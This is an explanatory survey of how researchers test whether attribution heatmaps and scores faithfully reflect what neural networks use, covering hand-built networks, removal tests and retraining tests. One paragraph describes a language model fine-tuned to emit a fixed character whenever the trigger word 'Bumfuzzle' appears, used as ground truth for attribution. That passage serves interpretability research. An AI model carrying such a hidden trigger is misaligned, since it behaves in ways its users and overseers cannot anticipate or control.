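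In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (May 2026), Cedro and Chlebus used outlines to test whether larger networks have better explanations. They compared 11 image networks with 7 million to 303 million parameters, using five attribution methods on chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients, photographs of pets, and X-rays of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). The largest network in a family scored significantly better in only 11 of 90 statistical tests of the effect of size. There was no significant difference in 48 of the tests, and most of the differences they found were small.

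Many of the heatmaps overlapped the outlines only slightly more than random ones would. A random ranking has an expected rank accuracy equal to the outline's share of the image, which averages about 0.30 for the pet images. Integrated gradients scored 0.33 to 0.36 on those images, and 0.20 to 0.24 on the COVID-19 images, where chance is about 0.18. If nearly all the heatmaps are close to chance, the test has little power to detect whether larger networks produce better heatmaps.

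Cedro and Chlebus also introduce dual-polarity precision, which averages the share of positive scores that fall inside the outline and the share of negative scores that fall outside. Random scores get 0.5, and the three gradient-based methods that scored individual pixels stayed between 0.495 and 0.504 on all three data sets. The measure is based on the assumption that everything outside the outline should count against the class, so a positive score for the grass lowers the result even if the network uses the grass as evidence for a cow.

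On the pneumothorax images, no network had a rank accuracy above 0.033 with any method, although the networks separated sick from healthy patients moderately well. The outlines cover only 1.4 percent of the image on average, so a slightly displaced heatmap can miss them. Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the networks may rely on evidence outside the outlines. If a network recognised treated patients by a chest drain, for example, a faithful heatmap would mark the drain and score close to zero. An attribution method that failed to find the evidence could score just as badly. Telling these cases apart would require changing the pixels outside the outline and checking whether the prediction changes.

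## Tests on networks with a known mechanism

A network trained on data with planted features may use only part of them. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) overlays geometric shapes on complex backgrounds and infers from about 99 percent test accuracy that the networks rely on the shapes. The test images have new backgrounds, which supports this inference, but high accuracy doesn't show whether a network uses a whole square or only its corners.

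In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on two images, one per class. Each had one object in the centre and another near the edge. The network classified both images correctly, even when the researchers kept only the edge objects. With only the central objects, it got one of the two right, which is chance. Training on two images is an extreme case, because a network needs to learn only one difference to tell them apart.

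Researchers can avoid this problem by setting the weights by hand. They can also train a network on data that let them change one feature without creating an off-distribution input, and then measure how the output responds.

### A network that counts coloured pixels

Zhang and colleagues built a network that finds the most common patch colour in an image. Each image has four patches of different colours on a dark grey background (RGB 20, 20, 20). Every pixel in a patch has a 50 percent chance of being grey instead.

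The first module detects colours. Its basic part checks whether a whole number $x$ is greater than $i$:

$$I_{>i}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-i-1)\bigr)$$

For $i = 4$, this gives $3 - 2 = 1$ at $x = 7$ and 0 at $x = 4$. Two such checks can detect one exact number, and three exact numbers make a colour:

$$I_N(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(I_{>N-1}(x) - I_{>N}(x)\bigr), \qquad C(r,g,b) = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) - 2\bigr)$$

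The detector $C$ outputs 1 only if all three values match the colour $(R, G, B)$.

The second module, the accumulator, adds up each detector's outputs over the whole image to give a pixel count for each colour. In one version of the accumulator all the weights are 1, while another looks more like a trained network because it has unequal weights that combine to give the same count. A final step called softmax turns the counts into probabilities that sum to 1.

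Because Zhang and colleagues know what the network counts, they can write down the correct attribution. Pixels of the winning colour get +1, and background pixels get 0. Pixels of the other patch colours get −1, because they raise their own colour's count and so lower the winning colour's probability.

The network also has channels that switch on when a pixel is neither a patch colour nor the background grey. These channels have random connections to the accumulator, so an unfamiliar colour changes the output unpredictably. This imitates how a trained network behaves on off-distribution inputs.

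### Which methods passed

Zhang and colleagues scale the scores $a_j$ to lie between −1 and 1 and compare them with the correct values $g_j$:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\sum_j |a_j g_j|}{\sum_j |a_j|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\sum_j |a_j g_j|}{\sum_j |g_j|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose the correct values for five pixels are (1, 1, −1, 0, 0) and a method gives (1, 0.2, −1, 0.2, 0). Precision, which here equals mass accuracy computed from absolute scores, is 2.2/2.4, or 0.92. Recall is 2.2/3, or 0.73, because the second pixel's score is too low, and $F_1$ is 0.81. Reversing every sign would leave all three numbers unchanged, so Zhang and colleagues also test positive and negative scores separately.

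A method passes if its $F_1$ is at least 0.5. Failing on one network refutes the claim that a method is faithful on every network of that kind, but passing doesn't prove it.

| Method | Result | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | Fails with a black baseline, passes with the background grey | Black switches on the extra channels |
| Occlusion, which covers small squares and records the change in output | Same | Same |
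| DeepSHAP | Passes if signs are ignored, fails on positive or negative scores alone | It finds the right pixels but often gives them the wrong sign |
| LIME | Passes or fails depending on how a program divides the image into regions | All pixels in a region share one score |
| Grad-CAM and information bottleneck attribution | Pass for the winning colour only, against a smoothed version of the correct map | Their maps are coarse and have no negative scores |

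The baseline effect comes from pixels the network was built to ignore. When integrated gradients starts from a black image, each background pixel changes from 0, an unfamiliar colour, to 20, a familiar one. As it changes, the extra channels switch off, and their random connections give the pixel a positive or negative score. When the baseline is grey, background pixels don't change and score 0.

The scores from the black baseline fail this test because, in the ground truth, grey represents the absence of information. They are still hard to call wrong. Painting a background pixel black does change this network's output, so the scores describe a real difference between the image and a black one. The network's builders know that grey is the uninformative value, but users of an ordinary network rarely know which baseline is.

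Zhang and colleagues also built a network that counts white pixels on a black background and outputs the remainder after division by 30. Integrated gradients and DeepSHAP had nearly perfect precision and recall with a black baseline, which here matches the true background. Information bottleneck attribution had the lowest $F_1$ of the nine attribution methods, although it came second of eight on the colour network when only the winning colour's pixels counted. A method's rank on one built network is therefore a poor guide to its rank even on another built network.

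### One behaviour at a time

For *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built small networks for tabular data, each with a single behaviour that could be tested separately. They also trained ordinary networks with three hidden layers on the same data. The table gives the average squared error against the expected scores, first for the built network and then for the trained ones. The Shapley values are estimates from random feature orders.

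| Behaviour | Expected scores | Integrated gradients | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Weight times value | 0.000 / 0.003 | 0.000 / 0.001 |
| Cancellation: a switch blocks another feature's effect | The full effect for the blocked feature, minus that effect for the switch | 0.175 / 0.060 | 0.055 / 0.068 |
| Interaction: a switch chooses another feature's weight | The full effect for the weighted feature, 0 for the switch | 0.000 / 0.084 | 0.073 / 0.074 |
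| Meaningful zero: the output changes when a feature is 0 | The change in output when the feature is set to 0 | 0.000 / 0.345 | 0.000 / 0.218 |
| Logical AND | Equal shares for features that differ from a comparison input | 0.000 / 0.044 | 0.010 / 0.045 |

Lee and colleagues say integrated gradients did poorly on cancellation because it depends on slopes. The switch pushes hidden units into the range where a ReLU is flat, so neither feature gets any credit. But the result also depends on how the expected scores were defined.

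Suppose the blocked feature $x$ would add 1 to the output on its own, and the switch $c$ removes that effect. Lee and colleagues turn on $x$ first and $c$ second, so the expected scores are 1 and −1. Integrated gradients gives (0, 0). Shapley values average both orders and give (1/2, −1/2), so each score's error is half as large as with integrated gradients. If $c$ came first, neither step would change the output, and the expected scores would be (0, 0), the same as those from integrated gradients.

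For the interaction network, Lee and colleagues turn on the switch first. Suppose that $x = 1$ has weight 1 when the switch is off and 3 when it is on. The switch alone changes nothing, so the expected scores are 3 for $x$ and 0 for the switch. With the opposite order, they would be 1 and 2. Integrated gradients must have given (3, 0) on the built network to have no error, so Shapley values of (2, 1) would be closer to (1, 2). Reversing the order of the features thus changes which method does better, for both behaviours.

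The perfect results of both methods don't show that they can detect a meaningful zero. Lee and colleagues give the example of a heart rate of 0, which matters a great deal to a diagnosis and so should ideally get a nonzero score. But their formula compares the feature with a baseline of 0, so the expected score for a heart rate of 0 is also 0.

KernelSHAP had an error of 0.470 on the cancellation network and 0.355 on logical AND, far above the errors of the other Shapley estimates. These errors more likely come from sampling too few coalitions than from its linear model, which Lee and colleagues blame, because the linear fit gives exact Shapley values when it covers every coalition.

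### Two zeros for a network that uses both features

The XNOR function outputs 1 if two binary inputs are equal and 0 if they differ. Dejl, Ayoobi and colleagues (2023), in *CAFE*, use a hand-built network for this function to argue that attribution methods miss conflicts between features. These weights fit their description and the scores they report:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \qquad f = 1 - h_1 - h_2$$

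The constant 1 is the bias of the output unit. At (1, 0), $h_1$ is 1 and the output is 0. At the input being explained, (1, 1), both hidden units are 0 and the output is 1.

With the baseline (0, 0), both features get a score of 0 from several methods, for different reasons:

- Gradient times input gives 0 because both hidden units are exactly at the corner of the ReLU, where software usually takes the slope to be 0.
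- Integrated gradients follows the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The two features are equal all along it, so the hidden units stay at that corner. Assigning the corner another slope wouldn't help, since the effects through $h_1$ and $h_2$ would cancel.
- Shapley values are 0 for the same reason as in the earlier example of two eligibility rules: each feature's effects in the two orders cancel.

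Any complete method that treats the features symmetrically must give each one a score of 0. The scores must sum to 0 because the output is 1 at both the input and the baseline, and they must be equal because the features have identical roles.

Scores of zero are correct for the input (1, 1) with the baseline (0, 0), because the network's output is the same at both points. The network still depends on both features, since changing either one alone lowers the output to 0. With the baseline (1, 0), the scores are (0, 1), and with (0, 1) they are (1, 0). If the reference distribution contains all four possible inputs equally often, the scores are (1/4, 1/4).

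CAFE, proposed by Dejl and colleagues, keeps positive and negative effects separate. At $h_1$, it records that $x_1$ would have raised the unit by 1 and that $x_2$ cancelled this. After doing the same for $h_2$, it assigns each feature scores of +1 and −1, and the bias a score of 1. This describes the conflict better than a pair of zeros. However, the two scores still add up to 0 for each feature, and a user setting determines how much of a cancelled effect CAFE reports. *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (2023), a later version of the paper, keeps the example.

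### Removing parts without leaving the training data

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues measure how a trained network responds when part of an image is removed, instead of setting the network's weights. They start from FunnyBirds, a dataset of computer-generated bird images that Robin Hesse and colleagues published in 2023. Each bird has a beak, eyes, feet, a tail, wings and a body, and the combination of parts determines its class. Removing the wings reveals the background behind them. Because the training images include birds with missing parts, an image without wings is in-distribution, and the drop in the network's output can serve as the wings' true contribution.

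The researchers extend this approach to three kinds of data. They turn the birds into black-and-white silhouettes, then convert each outline into a series of distances from the silhouette's centre. For tables, they use three features that can each take 101 evenly spaced values from 0 to 1. A feature's true contribution is the change in output when its value is lowered by one step of 0.01.

The main measure, similarity, converts each of two sets of scores to shares of its total, then adds up the smaller share for each feature. It equals 1 when the two sets of shares are identical.

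| Method | Silhouettes | Outlines | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | not tested | 0.980 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | not tested | 0.642 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |

No method came close to a similarity of 1 on silhouettes or outlines. LIME had the lowest similarity on silhouettes but the best result, 0.932, on a second measure, which checks whether relevant areas score higher than random ones. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain that LIME's regions separate the bird from the background, which raises its score on that measure, but it still assigns importance to the wrong parts.

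The gradient does well on tables largely because of how the true contribution is defined. The change in output over a step of 0.01 is almost the same as the slope times 0.01, so methods that agree with the gradient score well. For $f = x_1 + x_2$ at (0.8, 0.2), lowering either feature by one step has the same effect, so the true shares are 1/2 each. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline correctly divides the output into 0.8 and 0.2, but its similarity is only $0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7$.

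Removing one part at a time can also miss a part that the network uses. If either the beak or the tail is enough to identify a bird, removing only one leaves the output unchanged, so the test assigns both a true contribution of 0. Training on birds with missing parts may make a network more likely to learn this kind of redundancy.

### Knowing the mechanism but not the shares

The correct attributions differ between these tests even when the formula is fully known. For example, when $f = 2x_1 + x_2 + 3x_1x_2$ is evaluated at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), the first feature contributes 2 alone, the second contributes 1 alone, and their interaction adds another 3.

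| Rule | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn on each feature alone | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Remove each feature alone | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Turn on $x_1$ first, then $x_2$ | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Turn on $x_2$ first, then $x_1$ | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Shapley values or integrated gradients | 3.5 | 2.5 | 6 |

The output rises by 6, so completeness rules out the first two rows but not the other three, and those rows differ on which feature is more important. Reporting the joint effect (3) separately would avoid having to choose among them, but the result would no longer be one score per feature.

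The same ambiguity affects the ground truth for the colour network, which gives −1 to every pixel of a losing colour. Suppose the three colours in a tiny image have 5, 4 and 1 pixels. Removing a pixel of the second colour raises the winner's probability from 0.721 to 0.867, while removing the only pixel of the third colour raises it to 0.727. The first change is about 24 times as large, so the equal scores of −1 correctly show the direction of the effects but not their size.

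Every rule in the table gives both features a nonzero score and would give 0 to a third feature that isn't in the formula. A nonzero score for a feature the network doesn't use is therefore better evidence of a fault than a score of the wrong size. The exception is a method that uses a conditional reference, which can give unused features nonzero scores by design.

A score of 0 is weaker evidence, and not only for XNOR. If an image has 90 white pixels, the white-pixel network outputs 0, as it does for a black image, so a complete and symmetric method must score each white pixel 0. Yet removing any one of them changes the output from 0 to 29.

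### From built networks to trained ones

Built networks can behave in ways that training is unlikely to produce. For example, the colour detectors respond only very close to one exact colour. On the straight line from the background grey to the orange (255, 127, 0), the orange detector outputs 0 until the last 1/362 of the way. For a method that follows this line, the change is probably much more abrupt than it would be in a trained image network.

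One of the built networks in *AttributionLab* has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, which makes it comparable in size to a small image network, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their networks don't fully resemble trained ones. They found similar patterns in heatmaps from a network trained on photographs, such as DeepSHAP giving opposite signs to neighbouring pixels of similar colour. But they didn't know which pixels that network used, so they couldn't confirm from the heatmaps that the same fault was present.

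Lee and colleagues compared built and trained networks more directly by testing both on the same data. On cancellation, Shapley values had less than a third of the error of integrated gradients for the built network, but slightly more error for the trained ones. On interaction, integrated gradients was perfect for the built network but slightly worse than Shapley values for the trained ones. The differences between methods on trained networks were small compared with the variation between runs, so the clear rankings on built networks mostly disappeared. Lee and colleagues suggest that trained networks spread a cancellation over many hidden units, so fewer slopes become zero. The trained networks also didn't learn the functions perfectly, so some of the apparent attribution error may reflect what they learned.

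Built networks can also make a method look better than it is. Lee and colleagues measured how much the scores change after tiny input shifts where a function's slope changes suddenly. For integrated gradients, this measure was 1.9 on the built network but 17.9 on the trained ones. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025) warns that simple functions may not show significant differences between methods.

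Training a network to have one known behaviour makes only part of its mechanism known. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model to answer with a single Chinese character whenever a prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle". They measured how much attribution this trigger received relative to the other words. In the most strongly trained version, removing one word at a time scored 1.00, Shapley sampling 0.67 and integrated gradients 0.04. In a more mildly trained version, no method scored above 0.08. The training fixes what the model does when the trigger is present, but not how it combines the trigger with other words, so low scores don't necessarily mean that the methods failed.

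Software faults found in these tests are more likely to affect other networks too, because the same code runs on every network. One network built by Lee and colleagues has features that add the same amount to every class and therefore never affect the class probabilities. DeepLIFT should assign these features zero attribution, but the version in Captum, a widely used software package, had an average error of 62.9. Captum applied a normalisation step at the wrong stage, and correcting this reduced the error to 0.

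## Tests that remove features from the input

A removal test replaces the features with the highest scores and records how far the network's output falls. Anyone who can run a network can do this, whereas few people can rebuild theirs so that they know its mechanism. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) describes the two main versions, deletion and insertion, as the most popular measures of faithfulness.

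### Deletion and insertion step by step

A deletion test has five steps:

1. Rank the features by score, highest first.
2. Replace the top feature, or a small batch of top features, according to the removal rule.
3. Run the network on the altered input and record its output for the class it originally predicted.
4. Continue down the ranking until every feature, or a fixed share of them, has a replacement value.
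5. Average the recorded outputs.

This average is the area under the curve of the output against the share of features removed:

$$\text{deletion} = \frac1L\sum_{k=1}^{L} f\bigl(x^{(k)}\bigr)$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the input after $k$ removals and $L$ is the number of removals. A lower value counts as better.

Insertion starts from an input made entirely of replacement values and restores the real ones, highest score first. A higher average counts as better. Restoring the top $k$ features is the same as removing all the others, so a full insertion test is a deletion test that starts from the bottom of the ranking, as Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*.

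Both tests assume that a larger or faster change in output means a more faithful ranking. They ignore the size of the scores, so multiplying every score by ten doesn't change the result. They can also disagree with each other. An example is $f = \max(x_1, x_2) + 0.4x_3$ at (1, 1, 1), with removed features set to zero. The first two features are interchangeable, so there are only three distinct rankings.

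| Ranking | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | 0.60 | 1.13 |
| $x_1, x_3, x_2$ | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| $x_3, x_1, x_2$ | 0.67 | 1.07 |

The ranking that scores best on insertion scores worst on deletion. Either $x_1$ or $x_2$ is enough to keep the output high, so a ranking only has to place one of them early to do well on insertion, but must place both early to do well on deletion because the output doesn't fall much until both are removed.

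Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, give a condition under which one ranking is best at every step of an insertion test. The best set of $n+1$ features to keep must always contain the best set of $n$. They concede that this condition is arguably unrealistic for many real models, but say that anyone who draws a single heatmap implicitly assumes it.

### How the removal rule picks the winner

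Even for a linear function, the best ranking of features can depend on how the test removes them. For $f = 3x_1 + x_2$ at the input (1, 4), setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output by 3, and setting $x_2$ to zero lowers it by 4, so $x_2$ ranks first. If the test instead lowers each feature by one unit, the output falls by 3 for $x_1$ and by 1 for $x_2$, so $x_1$ ranks first.

| Removal rule | Fall when $x_1$ goes | Fall when $x_2$ goes | Deletion score, $x_1$ first | Deletion score, $x_2$ first |
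|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 3 | 4 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Lower by one unit | 3 | 1 | 3.5 | 4.5 |

The first rule gives a better result when $x_2$ is ranked first, and the second when $x_1$ is. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline and the plain gradient both describe the function correctly, but integrated gradients gives the scores (3, 4) and so does better under the first rule, while the plain gradient gives (3, 1) and does better under the second.

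Picard and colleagues state this as two propositions about linear models, $f(x) = \sum_i w_ix_i + b$. The first concerns setting features to zero. The feature removed first is missing from all $d$ recorded outputs, the second from $d-1$ of them, and so on. If $u_i$ is the feature removed at step $i$, the recorded outputs therefore sum to

$$d\,f(x) - \sum_{i=1}^{d}(d-i+1)\,w_{u_i}x_{u_i}$$

This is smallest when the features with the largest $w_ix_i$ are removed first. Gradient times input, integrated gradients with a zero baseline and occlusion all produce that order. So does RISE, which covers random parts of the input and scores each feature by the average output when that feature is visible. The proof in the appendix leaves out the minus sign, but its conclusion is correct.

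The second proposition has a more serious sign error. It removes a feature by adding random noise between 0 and 1. The noise averages 1/2, so adding it to feature $i$ changes the expected output by $+w_i/2$, and a ranking has to start with the smallest weights to keep the output low. Picard and colleagues conclude that the gradient and SmoothGrad are optimal because they rank features by weight, largest first, but that order is the worst possible. In the example above, adding noise to $x_1$ first gives an average of 8.75, while starting with $x_2$ gives 8.25.

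The proposition would hold if the test subtracted the noise. If the noise averaged zero, the expected output of a linear model wouldn't change, and every ranking would tie. The main point still holds despite the error, because the best order depends on $w_ix_i$ under one rule and on $w_i$ alone under the other.

### Eleven removal rules on photographs

Picard and colleagues then tested the effect on ResNet50, a standard image network, trained on the ImageNet photographs. In the first experiment, they ran deletion with more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 images and varied the removal rule. They used 11 rules in all:

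- a single colour, which was zero, a random colour, the average or median colour of the data set, or the average colour of the image itself;
- random noise from a uniform or a normal distribution;
- the image's own pixels, shuffled across the whole image or only within a small area;
- a version of the image with its frequency components scrambled, in either their strength or their position.

The ranking of the methods under deletion changed considerably with the rule, so an author could choose a rule under which a preferred method ranks first.

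Across the 11 rules and 14,000 explanations, insertion ranked the methods much more consistently than deletion. Picard and colleagues then measured how unusual each altered image was for the network, using the distance between its internal representation and that of the nearest training image. But on average, about 80 percent of the insertion score came from off-distribution images, while most of the deletion score came from images that were still fairly ordinary.

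The difference arises because the tests start from different images. Deletion starts with the real photograph, and the output usually falls while much of the photograph is still there. Insertion starts with an image made entirely of replacement pixels, so a method does well if it takes few steps to get the network out of this strange state. Stable rankings are therefore not very reassuring, since they may show only that the network reacts similarly to many kinds of strange image.

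A further test used a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches, with nine rules and 6,000 explanations. Deletion was as unstable as before, and insertion was less stable than on ResNet50.

Stefan Blücher and colleagues proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score to make the ranking of methods depend less on the rule for removing features. Picard and colleagues tried this with ten rules and 12 methods and found that the ranking still changed with the rule. They suspect that the ranking looked stable in the earlier test because that test left out the rules that remove the most information.

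### Looking for an empty image

A good removal rule should take away the information in the removed pixels and leave an image that the network can process normally. Picard and colleagues measured the first by how far the network's outputs fell and the second by the distance to the nearest training image. None of the existing rules did well on both, and those that removed more information generally produced images farther from the training images.

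Most of the replacements were not neutral either. The network confidently predicted a class for most images made only of replacement pixels.

Filling the gap with a generative model avoids strange images but can put the deleted feature back. Picard and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful attribution marks the snow. The test deletes it, but the generative model fills the gap with new snow because the rest of the image shows a dog outdoors in winter, and the network's output hardly changes. The attribution then looks wrong because there is still snow in the image. The conditional reference in Shapley values involves the same trade-off.

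Their own solution is to search for an image that leaves the second-to-last layer of the network as inactive as possible:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi}\,\bigl\|f_\ell\bigl(\mathcal F^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\bigr)\bigr\|^2$$

Here $f_\ell$ is the network up to that layer, and $\mathcal F^{-1}$ turns a list of frequency components into an image. The strength $r$ of each component is fixed at its average over the data set, and the search changes only the phases $\varphi$, which determine where patterns appear. If the search succeeds, the last layer receives only zeros and outputs its biases.

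This image removed information more effectively than the usual replacements while staying closer to the training data. But its closeness to the training data follows partly from the design. As Picard and colleagues note, an image with zero activations can be no farther from the training data than the training image with the smallest activations. The search may also miss the best image. A better balance between the two requirements doesn't show that the resulting ranking of methods is correct, because the true ranking for ResNet50 is unknown.

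### How far the tests agree with one another

If different tests all measured faithfulness, they should broadly agree. Gevaert and colleagues compared 14 tests on eight image collections, from handwritten digits to ImageNet, using 256 correctly classified images from each. Besides deletion and insertion, the tests included:

- removing whole regions instead of single pixels;
- counting the removals needed before the predicted class changes;
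- Sensitivity-n, which removes random sets of $n$ features and checks how well the sum of their scores correlates with the change in output;
- pasting in a patch designed to change the prediction and checking whether the highest scores fall on it.

Most pairs of tests had low correlations, so the tests apparently measure different properties. Correlations between versions of the same test were higher. The table shows the values on ImageNet for three removal rules.

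| Removal rules compared | Deletion | Insertion | Removing regions | Removals until the class changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average colour and blur | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Average colour and noise | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Blur and noise | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.70 |

Gevaert and colleagues conclude that one version of each test is generally enough, while *Back to the Baseline* found that deletion was the test that depended most on the rule. Both findings can hold because the studies measured different things. Gevaert and colleagues took one attribution method at a time, correlated its test scores between rules across images, and averaged the results over methods. A high correlation means that the same images score high under both rules. For example, if the network gives the original image a high output, its deletion score may be high under every rule. The rules could still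 disagree about which method is best, which is what *Back to the Baseline* examined.

Another design difference may explain the lower correlations for insertion. Gevaert and colleagues stopped deletion after 15 percent of the pixels to limit off-distribution effects. If they applied the same limit to insertion, at least 85 percent of every image in that test was replacement material, so switching from blur to noise changed most of the image.

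They also checked whether each method did significantly better than a map of random scores. The results varied by data set:

- On handwritten digits, most methods beat the random map on nearly all tests.
- On pictures of clothing, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation and the Grad-CAM family did much worse than the other methods.
- On small colour photographs and on all three collections of larger ones, the methods split into two groups. Methods with coarse maps, such as Grad-CAM, LIME and KernelSHAP, did better on some tests, and methods with fine-grained maps, such as DeepSHAP and expected gradients, did better on others.

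Coarse maps tended to do best on the patch test, while fine-grained maps tended to do best on deletion. Gevaert and colleagues suggest that only a few pixels of the patch may drive the prediction. A fine-grained map that marked just those pixels would do well on deletion but badly on the patch test, where the whole patch is assumed to matter.

A random map is also a low bar. Gevaert and colleagues mention an edge detector as a more demanding comparison.

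The results for single images are less reliable than the averages. Most tests ranked the methods quite differently from one image to the next, and insertion was among the least consistent tests on nearly every data set. The rankings also differed between data sets. DeepSHAP extends DeepLIFT and takes more computation. By most tests, it beat DeepLIFT on 60 to 80 percent of ImageNet photographs but did worse on most of the handwritten digits. Gevaert and colleagues therefore recommend testing methods on the data and network in question instead of relying on published rankings.

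### Removing features and training again

The main remedy for off-distribution images has been to train a new network on them. Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed this test, called ROAR (remove and retrain), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). An experimenter computes attributions for every image, replaces a fixed share of the highest-scoring pixels with a constant colour, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Because the new network is trained on such images, a fall in accuracy should reflect lost information rather than unfamiliar input. A larger fall indicates a better attribution method.

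Hooker and colleagues first demonstrated the idea on artificial data with 16 features, of which four were informative. If a ranking removes the 12 uninformative features first, accuracy should stay level until 75 percent of the features are gone. It did so only when the model was retrained.

Retraining takes a lot of computation because each method needs a new network at each removal level. Hooker and colleagues also repeated every training run five times. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five removal levels with three repeats, which took 120 training runs.

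Several well-known methods did poorly in early tests. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues applied ROAR to small colour photographs in their work on information bottlenecks. When they used integrated gradients, DeepSHAP or guided backpropagation to choose which pixels to remove, accuracy didn't fall until 70 percent were gone. It fell much sooner with Grad-CAM and the bottleneck methods. Integrated gradients also did poorly in the 2019 comparison, despite satisfying completeness and sensitivity.

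These results may partly reflect how scattered or smooth the maps are. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are similar, so a new network can still recognise an object after scattered pixels are removed, but not after one solid patch is removed. Zhang and colleagues suspected this effect, and when they smoothed the maps from their own method, its result improved to match the best ones.

Smoothing a finished map doesn't involve the network, so it can't add information about the network. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) bases its criticism of the ROAR test on this point, which is an instance of the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Smoothing could still make a noisy ranking more accurate by averaging out errors, so a better result after smoothing is not always spurious. The paper recommends reporting each map's ROAR score together with how much the map varies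 from pixel to pixel. It also warns that the structure of the data affects the results, regardless of the quality of the network or the attribution.

### A different network

A deeper objection is that ROAR tests a retrained network, not the one that the attribution explains. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the two networks differ, although they share an architecture. The retrained network learns from different data and may use different features.

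Suppose a network uses $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, an exact copy of it. A faithful attribution ranks $x_1$ first. In a deletion test, removing $x_1$ changes the network's output. ROAR instead trains a new network without $x_1$. The new network learns to use $x_2$, so its accuracy stays the same and the faithful attribution looks uninformative. Similarly, Shah and colleagues' networks used the digit and ignored the vehicle, but a network trained without the digits could learn to use the vehicles.

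Hooker and colleagues suggest removing increasing shares of the features and looking for a sudden drop in accuracy when the last redundant copy is gone. This can show that copies exist, but not which copy the original network used. Gevaert and colleagues left ROAR out of their comparison for this reason. In their view, it measures how informative features are in the data (data ground truth), while the methods they tested are meant to capture model ground truth.

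Retraining also lets the new network read the label from the shape of the gap. If an attribution marks precisely the strokes of a handwritten digit, removing them leaves a hole in the shape of that digit. The new network can recognise the hole, so its accuracy stays high because the attribution was so precise. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes this leak and two attempts to prevent it:

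- ROAD (remove and debias), which Rong and colleagues proposed in 2022, fills each removed pixel with a noisy average of its neighbours, which makes the outline of the gap harder to detect. It can then do without retraining.
- EVAL-X trains one substitute network on images in which each pixel has a 50 percent chance of being masked. The gaps are random, so their shape says nothing about the label during training, and the same substitute can test every attribution method.

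EVAL-X still tests a substitute for the original network. ROAD can test the original, but its filled-in images may be unfamiliar to the network, and an average of neighbouring pixels may keep some of the information that ROAD is supposed to remove. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* extends its warning to ROAD. *GOAR* proposes another version of retraining, meant to give results that don't depend on the coordinates used to describe the input.

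Recent work on language models has changed what the test measures. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) includes a supplementary experiment that removes 5 percent of the word pieces at a time and measures how often the predicted class flips. Counting flips ignores changes in probability that don't affect the decision, and it doesn't settle what to put in place of a missing word.

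### When the test and the method share a reference

In a linear model, replacing feature $i$ with the value $r_i$ lowers the output by $w_i(x_i - r_i)$. Integrated gradients and baseline Shapley give the feature exactly this score when their baseline is $r$. A method whose baseline matches the test's replacement values therefore produces the best possible ranking, whatever those values are. Its high score on the test does not show that $r$ was a sensible choice.

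Because networks are not linear, a matching baseline no longer guarantees the best score, but it can still help. Value Zeroing scores features by the effect of setting them to zero. The 2026 language-model paper similarly argues that in theory no method should beat it on deletion and insertion when the test records the change in probability. This claim is too strong if features are scored one at a time. For $\max(x_1, x_2) + 0.4x_3$ at (1, 1, 1), setting a single feature to zero changes the output only for $x_3$, so such a method ranks $x_3$ first and gets a deletion score of 0.67, while the best ranking gets 0.60.

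Møller and colleagues train an attribution method, Ra-NEM, on the test itself. It adds a second network that takes the internal activations of a fixed image classifier as input and outputs a score for every pixel. During training, the method picks a random number $k$, keeps the $k$ highest-scoring pixels and replaces the rest with zeros, a blur or noise. The second network learns to choose pixels that keep the classifier's probability for its original class high.

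Ra-NEM was trained on 10,000 ImageNet photographs and compared with eight other methods on 1,000 more, using four classifiers. Each method was measured by its insertion score with a blurred baseline minus its deletion score with a baseline of zeros. Ra-NEM averaged 0.494, compared with 0.422 for RISE, 0.374 for integrated gradients and 0.294 for the gradient. It came first on three classifiers and fifth on VGG16, where RISE came first.

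The order of three methods on one classifier also stayed the same when Møller and colleagues changed the removal rule:

| Method | Noise | Zero | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.429 | 0.466 | 0.261 |
| RISE | 0.266 | 0.267 | 0.198 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.138 | 0.191 | 0.160 |

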